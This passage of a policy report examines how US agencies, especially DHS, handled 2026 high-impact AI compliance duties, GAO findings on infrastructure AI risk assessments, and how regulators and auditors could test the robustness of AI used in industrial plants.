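Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer could lift some or all of the duties by waiving a requirement, classifying a system as a small and temporary pilot, or accepting a written determination that a system was not high-impact after all.

### How Homeland Security met the deadline

DHS already had some experience with similar duties under an earlier memorandum. In December 2024, it counted 39 AI uses that affected safety or rights, 29 of them deployed (DHS, 2024). Of the deployed uses, 24 already complied and five had short extensions, and DHS issued no waivers.

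The 2026 deadline went less smoothly. In January, FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, before the agency had finished assessing its impact. DHS was also among the departments that had published no update when FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days.

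DHS published its update in July. It listed more than 50 high-impact uses and gave risk-management details for most of them, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had also changed the status of several systems:

| System | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile identity checks for travellers | No longer high-impact; risk details removed | None |
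| Search tool for visa records | No longer high-impact | Output is not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE licence-plate reader | Moved from deployment back to pilot; risk details removed | None |
| TSA screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None, but risk details added |
| Coast Guard tool for finding people in the water | Retired | Not reported |
| ICE score for predicting who might abscond | Retired | Not reported |
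| ICE tool for screening job applications | Retired | Not reported |

DHS also retired a coding tool that was not high-impact. FedScoop does not mention any DHS waivers, so it is unclear whether DHS issued any. Waivers were rare across the government in April. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one, for a system it did not class as high-impact.

The deadline changed how some agencies acted. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 deployed high-impact systems and withdrew four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every system that did not meet the requirements. But agencies could also reduce their duties by reclassifying systems, as the Department of Energy did with two general-purpose assistants. Both changes may have been right, but without a published reason, outsiders cannot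 tell whether an agency is correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

These cases provide little evidence about plants. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS uses AI mostly for law enforcement. The inventories also record only whether an agency says it tested a system, not whether the test was good.

### Does guidance change practice?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined an earlier attempt to assess AI risks in infrastructure. An October 2023 executive order had given the federal agencies responsible for each sector 90 days to do this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares all 17 of the resulting assessments with six basic steps:

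| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To evaluate the level of risk, an agency has to combine the harm an event would cause with how likely the event is. Only one assessment identified likelihood. Without risk levels, agencies could not sensibly prioritize measures.

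Most of the agencies said they had followed DHS's template, which had sections for the method, uses, risks and mitigations. It did not ask for likelihood or risk levels, or for mitigations matched to risks. The agencies did well on most of what the template asked for and badly on what it left out. Guidance therefore seems to have influenced them strongly, but the order had required them to produce an assessment, whereas a utility can ignore voluntary guidance.

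A better template would not have solved the whole problem, because CISA officials told GAO that there was little historical data on AI in infrastructure, and that data is still scarce. Even so, agencies could have ranked risks roughly, for instance by treating a password-guessing attack on an exposed controller as more likely than slow poisoning of the data in the plant's historian.

DHS agreed to fix the template. A revision in August 2024 had already closed some of the gaps, and DHS expected to close the rest by 31 March 2025. But President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due, and a wider review of infrastructure policy then delayed the work. In February 2026, the recommendation was still open, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page gave a new completion date of 31 March 2027. This two-year delay to a template is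 longer than the EU's 16-month delay to its rules for stand-alone systems. An agency can revise guidance quickly, but only if it has the staff and political backing.

No published survey appears to measure how many operators follow the official AI guidance. The closest evidence is the SANS finding that respondents did not know whether 26% of their AI deployments could send commands to control systems. An operator that had followed the December 2025 principles would have checked this, but many may not have had time to do so before the survey.

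### How could anyone measure "appropriate" robustness?

Voluntary guidance and binding rules share a weakness, because people can agree that a model should be robust without agreeing on how to measure robustness. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*), so lawmakers knew that the measurements were incomplete. A model's robustness score also depends on which attacks the testers try and how hard they try.

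*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes questions on whether a provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. The questions are useful, but a provider that has tested its model only with random noise might answer yes to both.

A regulator could set a narrower, testable requirement, such as that a detector must catch at least 95% of attacks in which one pressure reading drifts by 0.5 bar over a week. If the detector's true rate were only 95%, it would have about a 5% chance of catching 59 independent test attacks in a row (0.95⁵⁹). A supplier whose detector caught all 59 could therefore claim, with 95% confidence, to meet the requirement. If the detector missed one attack, the supplier would need 93 tests in total. The result would cover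 only that type of attack, and an attacker could choose another, but buyers could at least compare products.

An auditor can already check several other things at a plant:

| Question | How to check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the training data since it was signed? | Recalculate the hashes | Data that was false when signed |
| Can the AI send commands to a controller? | Inspect the network rules and try it on a test system | Staff acting on bad recommendations |
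| Can the plant return to conventional control? | Switch off the AI in a planned exercise and time the change | A failure that nobody notices |
| Is the model as accurate as the supplier declared? | Compare past predictions with what happened | Small declines, if there are few failures |
| How hard did testers try to fool the model? | Look for the attacks used, the testers' knowledge and the time they spent | Attacks that nobody tried |
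| Can the operator investigate a mistake? | Pick a missed failure and ask for the inputs, model version and training data | Sensors that gave false readings |

A regulator could make the first three checks compulsory now, because they have fairly clear pass marks and do not depend on solving the robustness problem. For attack tests, it could first require suppliers to disclose which attacks they tried and what happened, then set a pass mark once there are enough results to compare.
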